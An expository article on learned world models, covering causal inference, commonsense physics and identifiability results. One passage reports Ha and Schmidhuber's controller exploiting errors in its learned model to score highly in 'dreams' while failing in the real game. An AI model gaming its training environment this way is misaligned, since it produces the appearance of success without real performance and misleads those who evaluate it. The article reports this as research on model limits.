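# Causal Structure and Commonsense Physics in Learned World Models

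## What a world model is, and what causal and commonsense knowledge would add

A world model is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Engineers can write one by hand, as they do with the rules of chess or the equations of a flight simulator. Nobody knows how to write down the rules for most of the everyday world, so researchers instead train neural networks to predict recordings such as video, sensor logs, records of past actions, or text. An agent can use a world model to test an action before taking it. Testing in the model is cheaper and does less damage than testing in the real world.

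A network may predict recordings well because it has learned what causes what and how ordinary objects behave, or because it has learned regularities that held in its training recordings but stop holding once something changes. Both kinds of network can score similarly on data like the training data. Their performance differs in unfamiliar situations, which an agent will keep producing as it acts.

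### Craik's small-scale model and its descendants

The idea of a world model is older than the technology. The British psychologist Kenneth Craik considered prediction the central function of thought. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on the model before acting. His favourite example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to track the height of the tide at a given place. Craik held that the machine counts as a model, even though it looks nothing like the sea, because it shares a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. He also warned that any working model is an analogy and must break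 down somewhere.

Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into neural networks around 1990. His design, according to the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), paired a controller with a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Most later work builds on the version in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which split an agent for video games into three parts. A vision network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, 32 of them in a car-racing game. This list is the latent state, the model's internal summary of what it has observed. A memory network took the latent state, the agent's action and a running record of the game so far, and produced a probability distribution over the next latent state. A controller then chose the action. The controller had 867 adjustable parameters, compared with some 4.8 million in the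 other two networks, so nearly all of the agent's complexity was in the world model.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the vision and memory networks on 10,000 games of random play, without access to the score. The controller averaged 906 points on the racing game when it used both networks, just above the 900 needed to solve it. With only the vision network, it averaged 632 and wobbled off the track at sharp corners. For a shooting game in which monsters throw fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream. In the real game, that controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve it.

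The controller could also learn to exploit errors in the model. In early runs it found ways of moving that stopped the modelled monsters from firing, or that put out a fireball as it formed, neither of which worked in the real game. The results depended heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the predictions. At the lowest temperature the modelled monsters never fired, and a controller trained there scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 of random play. At a higher temperature the model became harder than the game, and the controller scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained the exploits by noting that a controller trained to maximize its score visits situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Extra randomness made these errors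 harder to exploit but did not correct them.

The name has since spread to systems that predict very different things, and four kinds matter most for the question of causes and objects. A sequence predictor takes a string of symbols, such as the moves of a board game, and predicts the next one. A latent predictor forecasts an internal summary of what comes next rather than every pixel; the best-known design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) of the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Genie produce frames, sometimes in response to a user's controls. Language models predict text and, unless they are also trained on images, can learn about cups and gravity only from what people have written. These kinds overlap. A language model is a sequence predictor, and Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network predicts sequences of latent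 states that a decoder can turn back into video.

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, sorts world models by their output. It starts from a loop in which an agent's action changes the state of the world, the state produces observations, and the observations inform the next action. The state is everything that is true of the world at a given moment, including every position and velocity, and no agent sees it directly. Renderers output observations as pixels for people to view. Simulators output the state itself, with geometry and physics that a program can compute on. Planners output actions. As an example of a renderer, the essay describes a video model that produces a drone shot of a city, where the buildings look flawless from above but fall apart if one tries to drive through the streets. World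 Labs sells a simulator and regards simulators as the most consequential of the three, but its point about the drone shot holds regardless of that commercial interest.

LeCun defines a world model more narrowly. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he described it as a system that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state "that will result from this action or intervention". ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes a shorter version, in which a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". LeCun's slides for the Brown lecture (2026) contrast systems that map a state straight to an action with systems that search for an action by predicting what each candidate would do. Only the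 second kind has a world model in his sense. Some of what World Labs calls planners would therefore not meet his definition, and neither would a video generator that accepts a text prompt but no actions.

LeCun's definition is more useful for asking about causes because it focuses on predicting the effect of an action. It does not include a way to test whether a model predicts that effect correctly, and the field has no agreed standard for doing so. *世界模型* (2026), a December survey of world models in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence examined 102 public benchmarks for world models, robotics, driving and drones. The academy found that the benchmarks were fragmented and that some of their developers were competing on their own tests.

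### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the standard vocabulary for what a causal model can do that a model that only predicts accurately cannot. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what one thing indicates about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Pearl writes an association as P(y | x), the probability of y if we observe x, and an intervention as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we set x from outside.

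A structural causal model can be used to answer all three. It is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives the general form as V = f(PA, U), where PA are the variable's direct causes, or parents, and U is its noise. The equations can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow to each variable from each of its parents.

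A barometer makes a convenient example. Philosophers have used it at least since Richard Jeffrey in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, because the falling needle and the storm are two effects of one cause. Suppose that three equations describe a region's weather:

- Pressure is low on 30% of days and normal on the rest.
- The barometer shows the true pressure 95% of the time and the opposite 5% of the time.
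- Each day has a random number between 0 and 1, standing for everything else about the weather. If pressure is low, a storm comes when the number is below 0.8. If pressure is normal, a storm comes when it is below 0.1.

The graph has an arrow from pressure to the barometer and another from pressure to the storm. It has none between barometer and storm.

We begin with association, which here means how likely a storm is when the barometer reads low. Out of 1,000 days, pressure is low on 300, and the barometer reads low on 285 of these. It also reads low, wrongly, on 35 of the 700 normal days, for a total of 320 low readings. Storms occur on 228 of the 285 low-pressure days and on an average of 3.5 of the 35 normal days, so P(storm | reading low) = 231.5/320, or about 0.72, which makes a low reading useful for predicting storms.

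Suppose someone pushes the barometer's needle down and holds it there. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that to compute the effect of do(X = x), one removes every arrow that leads into X and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Here, that means replacing the barometer's equation with "reading = low". The probability of low pressure is still 30% and the storm equation is unchanged, so P(storm | do(reading low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, the same as without the intervention. The result would also be the same if a stray magnet held the needle down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process from outside the system that need not involve a human being.

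The counterfactual takes three steps, which *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists as abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the barometer read low this morning and a storm came. Abduction infers the noise from these facts. Pressure was almost certainly low (228/231.5, or 98.5%), and the day's random number fell below the threshold for a storm. Action replaces the barometer's equation with "reading = normal". Prediction runs the equations again with the same pressure and random number. The storm equation does not include the barometer reading, so the storm would still have come, with probability 1.

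A predictor trained only on observed barometer readings and storms can learn that storms follow 72% of low readings, but not that the chance of a storm is 31% when someone sets the needle by hand. This leads to mistakes when a planner uses the predictor. Storms follow only 12% of normal readings, so a planner trying to reduce storms would fix the needle at normal and predict storms on 12% of days, when they would still occur on 31%.

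More records of the same kind would not help. A second model could have arrows running from barometer to pressure to storm, so that the reading affects the pressure. With suitable probabilities, it would reproduce the frequency of every combination of reading, pressure and storm exactly, yet its P(storm | do(reading low)) would be 0.72. Ruling it out requires knowledge that the frequency table does not contain. Pearl says more generally that passive observation cannot settle such questions "regardless of how big the data".

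Experiments do not settle every counterfactual either. For example, if a storm came on a low-pressure day, would it have come had the pressure been normal? In the model above, the storm means that the day's random number was below 0.8, and a storm under normal pressure would require that same number to be below 0.1, so the probability is one in eight. A second model could give each day two independent random numbers, one used under low pressure and the other under normal pressure. It would give the same probabilities as the first model for every observation and experiment, but its answer to the counterfactual would be one in ten.

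### Commonsense physics

Getting the arrows right is of limited use to a robot that does not represent the cup as a thing. Commonsense physics is the body of everyday expectations about how objects behave, most of which people never put into words:

- Persistence: an object goes on existing when nobody can see it.
- Continuity: it moves along a connected path and does not vanish in one place to reappear in another.
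- Solidity: two solid objects cannot pass through each other.
- Cohesion: an object holds together as it moves.
- Support: an object with nothing under it falls.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) draws on developmental psychology for this inventory. Infants show most of these expectations by about two months and come to understand support within their first year. The expectations differ by material. For example, a liquid may run through a grating that stops a ball.

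Such knowledge is also causal. A robot that knows unsupported objects fall can predict that removing a table will make the objects on it fall. But this knowledge is more general than a structural causal model. The barometer model, for example, covers only its three fixed variables. Someone who has handled cups knows roughly how a bowl will behave, because similar objects have similar causal properties. Lange and Kording (2025) observe in *Causality in the human niche* that structural causal models express this kind of analogy awkwardly at best. A world model for a kitchen has to identify which objects are present and apply general expectations to a new arrangement.

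Lake and colleagues proposed a similar test, which starts by training a network to predict how balls bounce in a box. The network should also cope with more balls, differently shaped objects, and boxes of other sizes tilted against gravity if it has learned something like Newton's mechanics, but not if it has learned only how those balls move in that box. As a contrast, they cited PhysNet, a network that judged whether towers of two to four blocks would fall. It matched people on photographs of real towers, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn that single judgment. People can also say what would happen if someone glued two of the blocks together or made one from lead.

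### Contents that people can check, and limits that somebody has stated

Even if a network passed the bouncing-ball test, its users would not know why it passed or when it would fail. Two further requirements address this: that a world model be interpretable and that it be principled. People can read and check an interpretable model's variables, the causal relations it represents between them, and its estimate of the present state. A principled model comes with stated conditions under which its predictions hold.

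Pearl's version of these demands is that causal assumptions should be transparent and testable. An analyst should be able to look at the assumptions and judge whether they are plausible, and the analyst or a machine should be able to find out whether the data contradict them. The barometer graph does well on both. Its missing arrow from reading to storm implies that, among low-pressure days, storms come just as often when the needle is wrong as when it is right, which anyone with a weather log can check. This check can't rule out the absurd model in which the needle controls the air pressure, because that model implies the same pattern. But a reader can see the mistake by looking at that model's graph, and nobody could see it by looking at several million unlabelled weights.

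Craik said that every model breaks down somewhere. A principled model would identify where, and Pearl also describes how a system could do this. His "inference engine" takes a question, the causal assumptions and the data, and checks whether the assumptions and the kind of data available determine an answer. If they do, it returns the formula and an estimate. If they do not, it reports that the question is unanswerable and stops. A neural network usually returns a prediction in either case.

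Guarantees of this sort hold only when the world fits their assumptions, and the usual assumptions poorly fit a setting as crowded and open-ended as a house or a street. For such settings, Lange and Kording prefer models that are "good enough" to act on to mathematical proofs that the data determine the right one. They still expect ideas from human causal thinking to make machine-learning systems easier to interpret. A designer may have to choose how much of one property to give up for another.

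### Whether any of this is required

Pearl claimed in 2018 that learning machines operate almost entirely at the level of association, and that they need the guidance of a model of reality to reach human-level intelligence. He argued that the levels are separate, so a system that only optimises some property of the data it observes stays at the level of association, whatever the property and however deep the network.

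The separation is sound, and the example of the needle that governs the air illustrates it. The claim that learning machines cannot go beyond association is weaker, because it assumes that they only observe. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised and unsupervised learning at Pearl's level of association, but places bandits, programs that learn by trying options and recording the rewards, at the level of intervention. Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network also learned from recorded actions, chosen at random, so its data included evidence about what actions do. Its problem was that random play reaches only a narrow range of situations.

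Lake and colleagues drew on psychology to make a similar demand, arguing that machines should build causal models that support explanation and should ground their learning in intuitive theories of physics and of other minds. Their best illustration is the Atari game *Frostbite*. A person who has played for a few minutes can switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing each level at the last moment, because a model of the game can be used for any goal. The deep networks of the time needed hundreds of hours of play to learn which button to press for one goal, and needed retraining for another. Lake and colleagues left open whether engineers should build the knowledge in or let the machine learn it. They limited their claim to machines meant to learn and think like people, and called building AI without that aim a perfectly reasonable strategy. People who cite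 the claim tend to omit this limit.

In that article, Lake and colleagues relied on the idea that people carry something like a game's physics engine in their heads and reason about a scene by running it forward. Davis and Marcus (2017) objected in a published commentary, *Causal generative models are just a start*, that human reasoning is richer than this. They argued that a model of a physical situation can be a set of constraints, and that people draw reliable conclusions from radically incomplete information. Someone who hears that a closed jar of marbles went across town in a van knows that the marbles are still in the jar, whereas a simulator would need the shape of the jar and the state of the road.

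Later evidence gives the objection some support. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people make characteristic errors in physical reasoning that seem incompatible with mental simulation, though simulating only part of a scene might explain them. An AI model could therefore simulate a scene accurately and still lack much of what people mean by common sense.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the premise that Pearl and Lake and colleagues share, decades earlier. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) argued that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit model of the world. His mobile robots ran many simple activities in parallel, each connected directly to sensors and motors, with no central description of the world. They worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks did allow some internal models, however. A historical study also titled *Intelligence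 without Representation* quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him, and his allowance for "representations which are partial models of the world".

Brooks supported his argument with working machines, and Lange and Kording concede the general point. Model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward without predicting their effects, produces adaptive behaviour, and many animals do well with little capacity to reason from an internal model. This approach suits an office, where a robot that bumps into a chair can back up and go round it. The case for a model is stronger when trial and error is expensive or dangerous, and when goals keep changing, as they do for people. Researchers have since used theorems to study whether an agent that handles many goals must acquire a world model somewhere in its network, even if nobody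 put one there.

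## What can be learned about causes from observation and from action

A network's data limit what it can learn about causes, because different causal models can fit the same data. Suppose two variables, X and Y, are each either 0 or 1. X is 1 half the time. Y is 1 in 80% of the cases where X is 1 and in 20% of those where X is 0. In 1,000 records, both are 1 about 400 times, both are 0 about 400 times, and each of the two mismatches occurs about 100 times. These counts are symmetrical, so they don't favour either causal direction. They fit a model in which X causes Y, and they fit one in which Y is a coin toss that X matches 80% of the time. They also fit a model in which neither variable causes the other, but X copies a hidden coin toss exactly and Y copies it 80% of the time.

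The models disagree as soon as somebody sets a variable from outside:

| Model | Chance that Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | Chance that X = 1 after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden cause drives both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Collecting more records cannot distinguish between the rows, but repeating these two experiments often enough would. The distinction between inferring and explaining is old. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) retells Aristotle's example of the planets. We can infer that the planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle, but their nearness explains why they do not twinkle.

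### Which arrows observation can fix

With three or more variables, observation can determine the direction of some causal arrows but not others. Verma and Pearl (1990) worked out which in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. Suppose links join a to b and b to c, but not a to c. The arrows can form a chain in either direction (a → b → c or a ← b ← c), or b can cause both of the others (a ← b → c). Observation can't distinguish these three graphs, because in all of them a and c are correlated overall but not among cases with the same value of b. If a and c both cause b (a → b ← c), they are uncorrelated overall but correlated among cases with the same value of b. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. The two faults are unrelated across all cars, but among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery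 than those with an empty one.

Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs can fit exactly the same distributions if and only if they have the same links, ignoring the arrowheads, and the same places where two unlinked causes share an effect. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent, and they cannot be told apart by observation alone, however much data is collected. The correct barometer graph (a common cause) and its rival in which the needle governs the air pressure (a chain) are Markov equivalent, so weather records could not distinguish them.

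To recover the right class of graphs from data, an analyst has to assume that causes don't run in a loop, that every common cause is among the measured variables, and that each independence in the data comes from a missing arrow rather than from two effects that happen to cancel. Statisticians call this last assumption faithfulness. Verma and Pearl cite an argument that exact cancellation has probability zero. That is reasonable if nobody chose the strengths of the effects, but engineers often choose them. For example, a good thermostat runs the heater just enough to keep the room's temperature steady, so the heater's output hardly correlates with the temperature.

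Video and sensor logs can reveal more about causes than unordered records because they show which event came first, and an effect cannot come before its cause. But this order does not rule out a hidden common cause. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm arrives, but it does not cause the storm; a drop in air pressure contributes to both.

Experiments shrink the equivalence classes, and the same graphical test shows which graphs remain equivalent. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) adds one node to the graph for each experiment, with an arrow into each variable the experimenter manipulates, and then compares links and meeting points as before. In the example of X and Y, an experiment on X adds an arrow into X. This arrow meets another at X if Y causes X, but not if X causes Y, so the two graphs are no longer equivalent.

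### The causal hierarchy theorem

Markov equivalence is a fact about graphs, whereas the causal hierarchy theorem covers every question at Pearl's three levels. By this theorem, for almost any structural causal model, there is another model of the same variables that matches it on everything anyone could observe but differs on the result of some intervention. There is also one that matches it on every observation and every experiment but differs on some counterfactual. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution over all models has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions exist for the step from experiments to counterfactuals, but *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that there are none for the step from observation to intervention.

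The theorem applies to variables with finitely many values and to mechanisms ordered so that causes cannot form a loop. Its most important condition is that every model counts as a candidate, including the one in which the needle governs the air. Anyone who can rule out some models on other grounds can learn more about causes, and much of causal inference consists of ruling them out. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define the field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and add that it requires assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. The theorem guarantees only that at least one causal question stays open, not that all of them do.

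*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes a case in which one physical assumption closes most of the gap between experiments and counterfactuals. A boat picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it off course. Before the trip, a world model can only predict the average over possible currents. Afterwards, the boat's final position shows what this particular current did, and we may want to know where another heading would have taken the boat in the same current. Data from separate trips cannot answer this, because no trip records two headings in one current.

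But if the engine and the current act as separate forces, a change of heading moves the boat's end point over a short step by about the same amount whatever the current. The counterfactual is then roughly the observed outcome plus the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings. On four simulators, this correction raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%, without retraining the models. It can fail at collisions, or when the hidden disturbance scales the command, as with a worn motor that delivers only part of the thrust. The trip records alone do not show which kind of disturbance is present, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

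### Why recorded actions do not settle the matter

Training a world model on actions often does not remove the first of these limits, because whoever took the actions had reasons for them, and those reasons may also be related to the outcomes.

Suppose that half the drives in a log are on icy roads and that the world model's inputs don't show the ice. The drivers can feel it, and they brake hard on 90% of dry roads but only 10% of icy ones. Hard braking stops the car in time with probability 0.95 on a dry road and 0.3 on ice. In 1,000 drives, drivers brake hard 450 times on dry roads and 50 times on icy ones. On average, the car stops in time in 427.5 + 15 of these 500 cases, a rate of 0.885. A world model trained to predict what follows hard braking will learn this rate, which will also hold in future logs from the same drivers. But if a controller brakes hard whatever the surface, half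 of its braking happens on ice, and the probability of stopping in time is P(stops in time | do(brake hard)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.625.

An error like this can make a planner choose the worse action. Suppose that the drivers brake gently whenever they do not brake hard, and that gentle braking stops the car in time 80% of the time on dry roads and 60% of the time on ice. Gentle braking has a success rate of only 62% in the log because the drivers mostly use it on ice, so a planner that relies on the log will always brake hard. But a car that always braked gently would stop in time 70% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a car that always braked hard.

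Resani and Shi (2026) point out in *Do-JEPA* that when a hidden cause affects both the behaviour and the scene, a model can fit the logs by crediting the wrong variable, and its prediction error does not show the mistake. Testing the model on more logs would not expose it either. Planning changes the policy, and *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that nobody should plan with a model that leaves out what the recorded policy saw, because its predictions may not hold after such a change.

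Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, explain when a prediction conditioned on an action is also a prediction about an intervention. Either the actions must have been chosen at random, or, given the state, no unmeasured factor may have influenced both the action and the outcome. Both cases also require consistency and positivity. Consistency means that "brake hard" in the log is the same act as the "brake hard" that the planner will select. Positivity means that every action has some chance of occurring in every state for which the planner needs predictions.

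*WhatIf* (2026) shows that information missing from the model's observations causes confounding only if it reached whoever chose the actions. If the drivers could not feel the ice either, they would brake hard equally often on both surfaces, and the log alone would give 0.625. Likewise, logs of the boat are usable if an autopilot steered by the same camera as the world model, but not if the skipper could feel the current. Recording the ice would also solve the problem, because a model could then learn 0.95 and 0.3 separately and average them according to how common ice is, which again gives 0.625.

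Laboratory data often meet the conditions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) gives fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots as examples, because their logs contain everything the controller knew. The conditions can fail in open-world settings, where the paper recommends measuring errors by resetting the scene and carrying out the alternative action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that people commonly treat a driving model's output for a substituted action as a counterfactual prediction. That output is not even an interventional prediction unless the logged actions carry no information about the world beyond the recorded history.

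Positivity fails because competent agents rarely do pointless things. In Push-T, a simulated task, an agent has to push a block to a target. In expert recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Because the action can be inferred from the state, a model can predict these recordings while ignoring the action it receives. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, tested models trained on Push-T on a variant in which the agent has to avoid the block. The positions and movements had all appeared in training, but not in these combinations. Several kinds of model failed on this and similar tasks, and prediction and planning got worse even for models that received the true positions instead of images. Training on random actions can help, but random play may never reach the situations that matter, as Ha and Schmidhuber's games showed.

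A simulator allows a better experiment than any road test because it can return to exactly the same state and try a different action. Resani and Shi save the simulator's complete state, run it forward once with an action and once with a reference action, and train the world model to predict the difference between the two futures. Everything else is the same in both runs, so the difference is the effect of the action. In one test from pixels, this reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a model trained on the same runs without comparing them. Training from scratch in this way made ordinary predictions less accurate, but applying the method to an existing model did not. The method depends on having a simulator whose physics is right.

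### Finding the variables in pixels

In all these examples, somebody has supplied the variables. A camera supplies only brightness values, none of which is a variable like "ice" or "cup". Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observed in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most work on causality starts from given variables. They used the term causal representation learning for the missing step of discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations.

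We cannot expect a network to find these variables under their usual names and in their usual units. For example, if a scene consists of a cup's height in centimetres and its temperature in degrees, a network that stores the temperature first and the height second, in inches, has lost no information. Variables are identifiable up to relabelling and rescaling if, under the stated assumptions, any two models that fit the data perfectly have the same variables except for their order and a reversible change of scale on each.

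A network could also store height plus temperature in one place and height minus temperature in another. It would still have all the information, but changing either number would change both facts about the cup. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, found a mixture of this kind on a simulated robot task. A decoder could recover the true state almost perfectly from one model's representation (R² = 0.989, where 1 is perfect), but the individual numbers in that representation scored only 0.485 out of 1 for how well they matched individual facts.

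Data alone cannot exclude such mixtures. If height and temperature are independent and each follows a bell curve, then after suitable scaling one can rotate the pair by any angle and get two new quantities that are also independent and also follow bell curves. Guarantees therefore have to come from assumptions about the world, and different assumptions protect different parts of a world model. Kori and Russo sort them by part:

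| Part of the world model | What may still differ between models that fit the data |
|---|---|
| The latent state as a whole | A reversible linear mixing and a shift; under stronger assumptions, only order, scale and offset |
| The set of objects | Which internal slot holds which object |
| The attributes of one object | A linear mixing and a shift within that object |
| The causal graph | The arrows that can differ within a Markov equivalence class |
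| The effects of actions | Only the labelling of states and actions, but the predictions are causal only under the conditions for action logs |

These guarantees about the parts of a model do not automatically extend to the whole. A network might identify both the red block and the blue block but attach the action "push the red block" to the blue one. Kori and Russo argue that the best plan in the learned model corresponds to the best plan in the world only if every part uses the same relabelling. They also assume that every relevant common cause appears in the observations or the inferred state, which rules out the invisible ice. They propose a framework and leave algorithms and experiments to later work.

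Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved a guarantee for a training method already in use. LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture that trains a network towards two goals. Two related views, such as neighbouring video frames, should have similar representations. Across the whole dataset, the representations should form a round, bell-shaped cloud, which stops the network from giving every frame the same one. The main theorem makes these assumptions about the world:

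- Independence: the latent variables are independent of each other, and each one changes without regard to the others.
- Stationarity: the variables have the same overall distribution in both views.
- Additive noise: a variable's next value is a function of its present value plus random noise.
- Gaussian form: each variable follows a bell curve, and its next value is a fixed fraction ρ of the present one plus Gaussian noise.

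It also assumes that the network outputs as many numbers as there are variables. The network then reaches the best possible score only if its representation is the true variables, rotated or reflected, because nonlinear distortions of the variables are harder to predict and so lower the score. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function of a variable has a correlation of 0.9 from one view to the next, but a quadratic component has only 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73. Klindt and colleagues also proved that the Gaussian is the only distribution with this property among worlds that meet the first three assumptions, and that a network scoring slightly below the best has only small errors in its representation.

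The result is limited for questions about causes. A rotation mixes the true variables, so no single number in the representation needs to stand for height or temperature. Rotation does preserve distances, and Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner whose costs depend only on quantities unchanged by rotation does exactly as well with the learned variables as with the true ones. The independence assumption is a more serious restriction. If every variable changes independently, no variable can affect another, so one ball can never knock another off a table. The theorem is about finding the state, and Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that a model must still learn what actions do.

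Liu and colleagues allow variables to affect each other and use actions to separate the mixed variables. With d variables, their theorem needs 2d + 1 actions that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. The learned variables then match the true ones except for their order and a reversible change of scale. The theorem also requires each observation to determine the complete state, and it treats actions as coming from outside the system, so the braking log would not qualify. In simulations that met the conditions, the matching score reached 0.958, but removing parts of the observation lowered it to as little as 0.531. Recovering the causal graph was harder, and even with a matching score of about 0.96, their best setting had an F1 score of roughly 0.70, a measure that accounts for both missed and false arrows.

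### How far real video meets the assumptions

Ordinary video violates most of these assumptions. A single frame does not show how fast objects are moving or what is behind a sofa. Several frames show speed, but not whether a surface is icy. Objects also collide, so their motions are not independent. Internet video rarely includes a record of actions. Some datasets, such as driving logs, do include one, but the people who took those actions could see and feel things the camera did not record.

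Klindt and colleagues concede that observations alone cannot show whether the true variables are Gaussian. They suggest that many relevant quantities are sums of numerous small influences and so tend towards a bell curve. When they trained LeJEPA on images of a simulated arm with two joints, the results depended heavily on how the data were collected. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian process that met the assumptions, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the learned representation. A linear function never explained more than 50% when the images came from an agent moving the arm towards goals. The goal-directed data broke several assumptions at once, so the test does not show which one mattered most.

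Evidence from real recordings is less direct, because nobody has the true variables to compare with. Liu and colleagues trained a model on video of three kinds of robot, and it predicted 20 steps ahead for two kinds it had never seen with an R² above 0.90. That score compares the model's predictions with its own encoding of the later frames, so it is evidence that the learned dynamics carry over to new robots, but it doesn't show that the model found the true variables. None of these theorems guarantees that a model trained on everyday video will find them.

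Klindt and colleagues recommend gathering training data through exploration that resembles a random walk. This is feasible for a robot arm in a laboratory but impractical for collecting driving data.

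## When capable agents must have learned a causal model

The limits so far concern what a learner can get from its data. We can also start with an agent that already copes well with change and work out what it must have learned.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is weaker than its title. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it only establishes that some optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as doing the same thing in every state, which requires no model. Richens and Everitt proved a result much closer to Conant and Ashby's title.

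### Coping with a changed environment

Their setting has causally connected variables, an agent that observes some of them and makes one decision, and a utility, which is a score that depends on the decision and some of the variables. Suppose a sailor in the region with the barometer reads it each morning and then either sails or stays in harbour. Staying is worth 0.5, sailing in fair weather 1 and sailing into a storm 0, so the sailor should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below one half.

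Storms follow 72% of low readings and 12% of normal ones, so the best rule is to sail unless the barometer reads low. A sailor who follows this rule earns 0.76 a day on average, while one who sails every day earns 0.69. An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible with the same observations, so the sailor who goes out every day has a regret of 0.07.

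Now suppose someone jams the needle at low. The old rule keeps the sailor in harbour every day, earning 0.5, although sailing every day would still earn 0.69. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that refers to no other variable. Jamming the needle is one, and swapping low and normal readings is another. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, which apply one local intervention with probability q and a different one otherwise, and they allow the agent to lose some of its observations. They chose these changes because a person can specify them without knowing the direction of the causal arrows, so the proof doesn't assume part of its conclusion.

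If an agent makes the best possible decision under every mixture of local interventions, then by their Theorem 1 its decisions determine the causal graph and all its probabilities for every variable that affects the utility directly or indirectly, even variables the agent never observes. This holds in almost all environments. Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents: if regret never exceeds δ, the decisions determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. The approximate graph may lack arrows for weak effects but contains no false arrows.

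Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone with the causal model can work out the best decision after any such change, and that an approximate model is enough to keep regret small. This holds for any utility that depends on the same variables, so a sailor and a farmer deciding when to bring in hay could use the same model.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The proof of Theorem 1 also provides a method for extracting the model, based on the points where the agent's best choice switches.

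Suppose we know what each outcome is worth to the sailor but know nothing about the weather. We take the barometer away and tell the sailor that, with probability q, something will force the pressure low, and that otherwise something will prevent a storm. The chance of a storm is then q × P(storm | do(pressure low)). The sailor sails when q is small and switches to staying in harbour when q reaches 0.625. The two choices are then worth the same, which, given the values of the outcomes, means the chance of a storm is 0.5. So P(storm | do(pressure low)) = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

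If we force the pressure to normal instead, sailing is already the better choice, so we mix this intervention with a guaranteed storm. The sailor switches at q = 0.556, which gives P(storm | do(pressure normal)) = 0.1. This differs from the probability under low pressure, so pressure affects storms. When we do the same with the needle, the sailor switches at q = 0.725 whether we push it to low or to normal. The chance of a storm is 0.31 both times, so the needle has no effect. If the needle governed the air pressure, the two probabilities would be 0.72 and 0.12. We can therefore rule out that model from the choices of a sufficiently adaptable sailor, though we could never do so from weather records.

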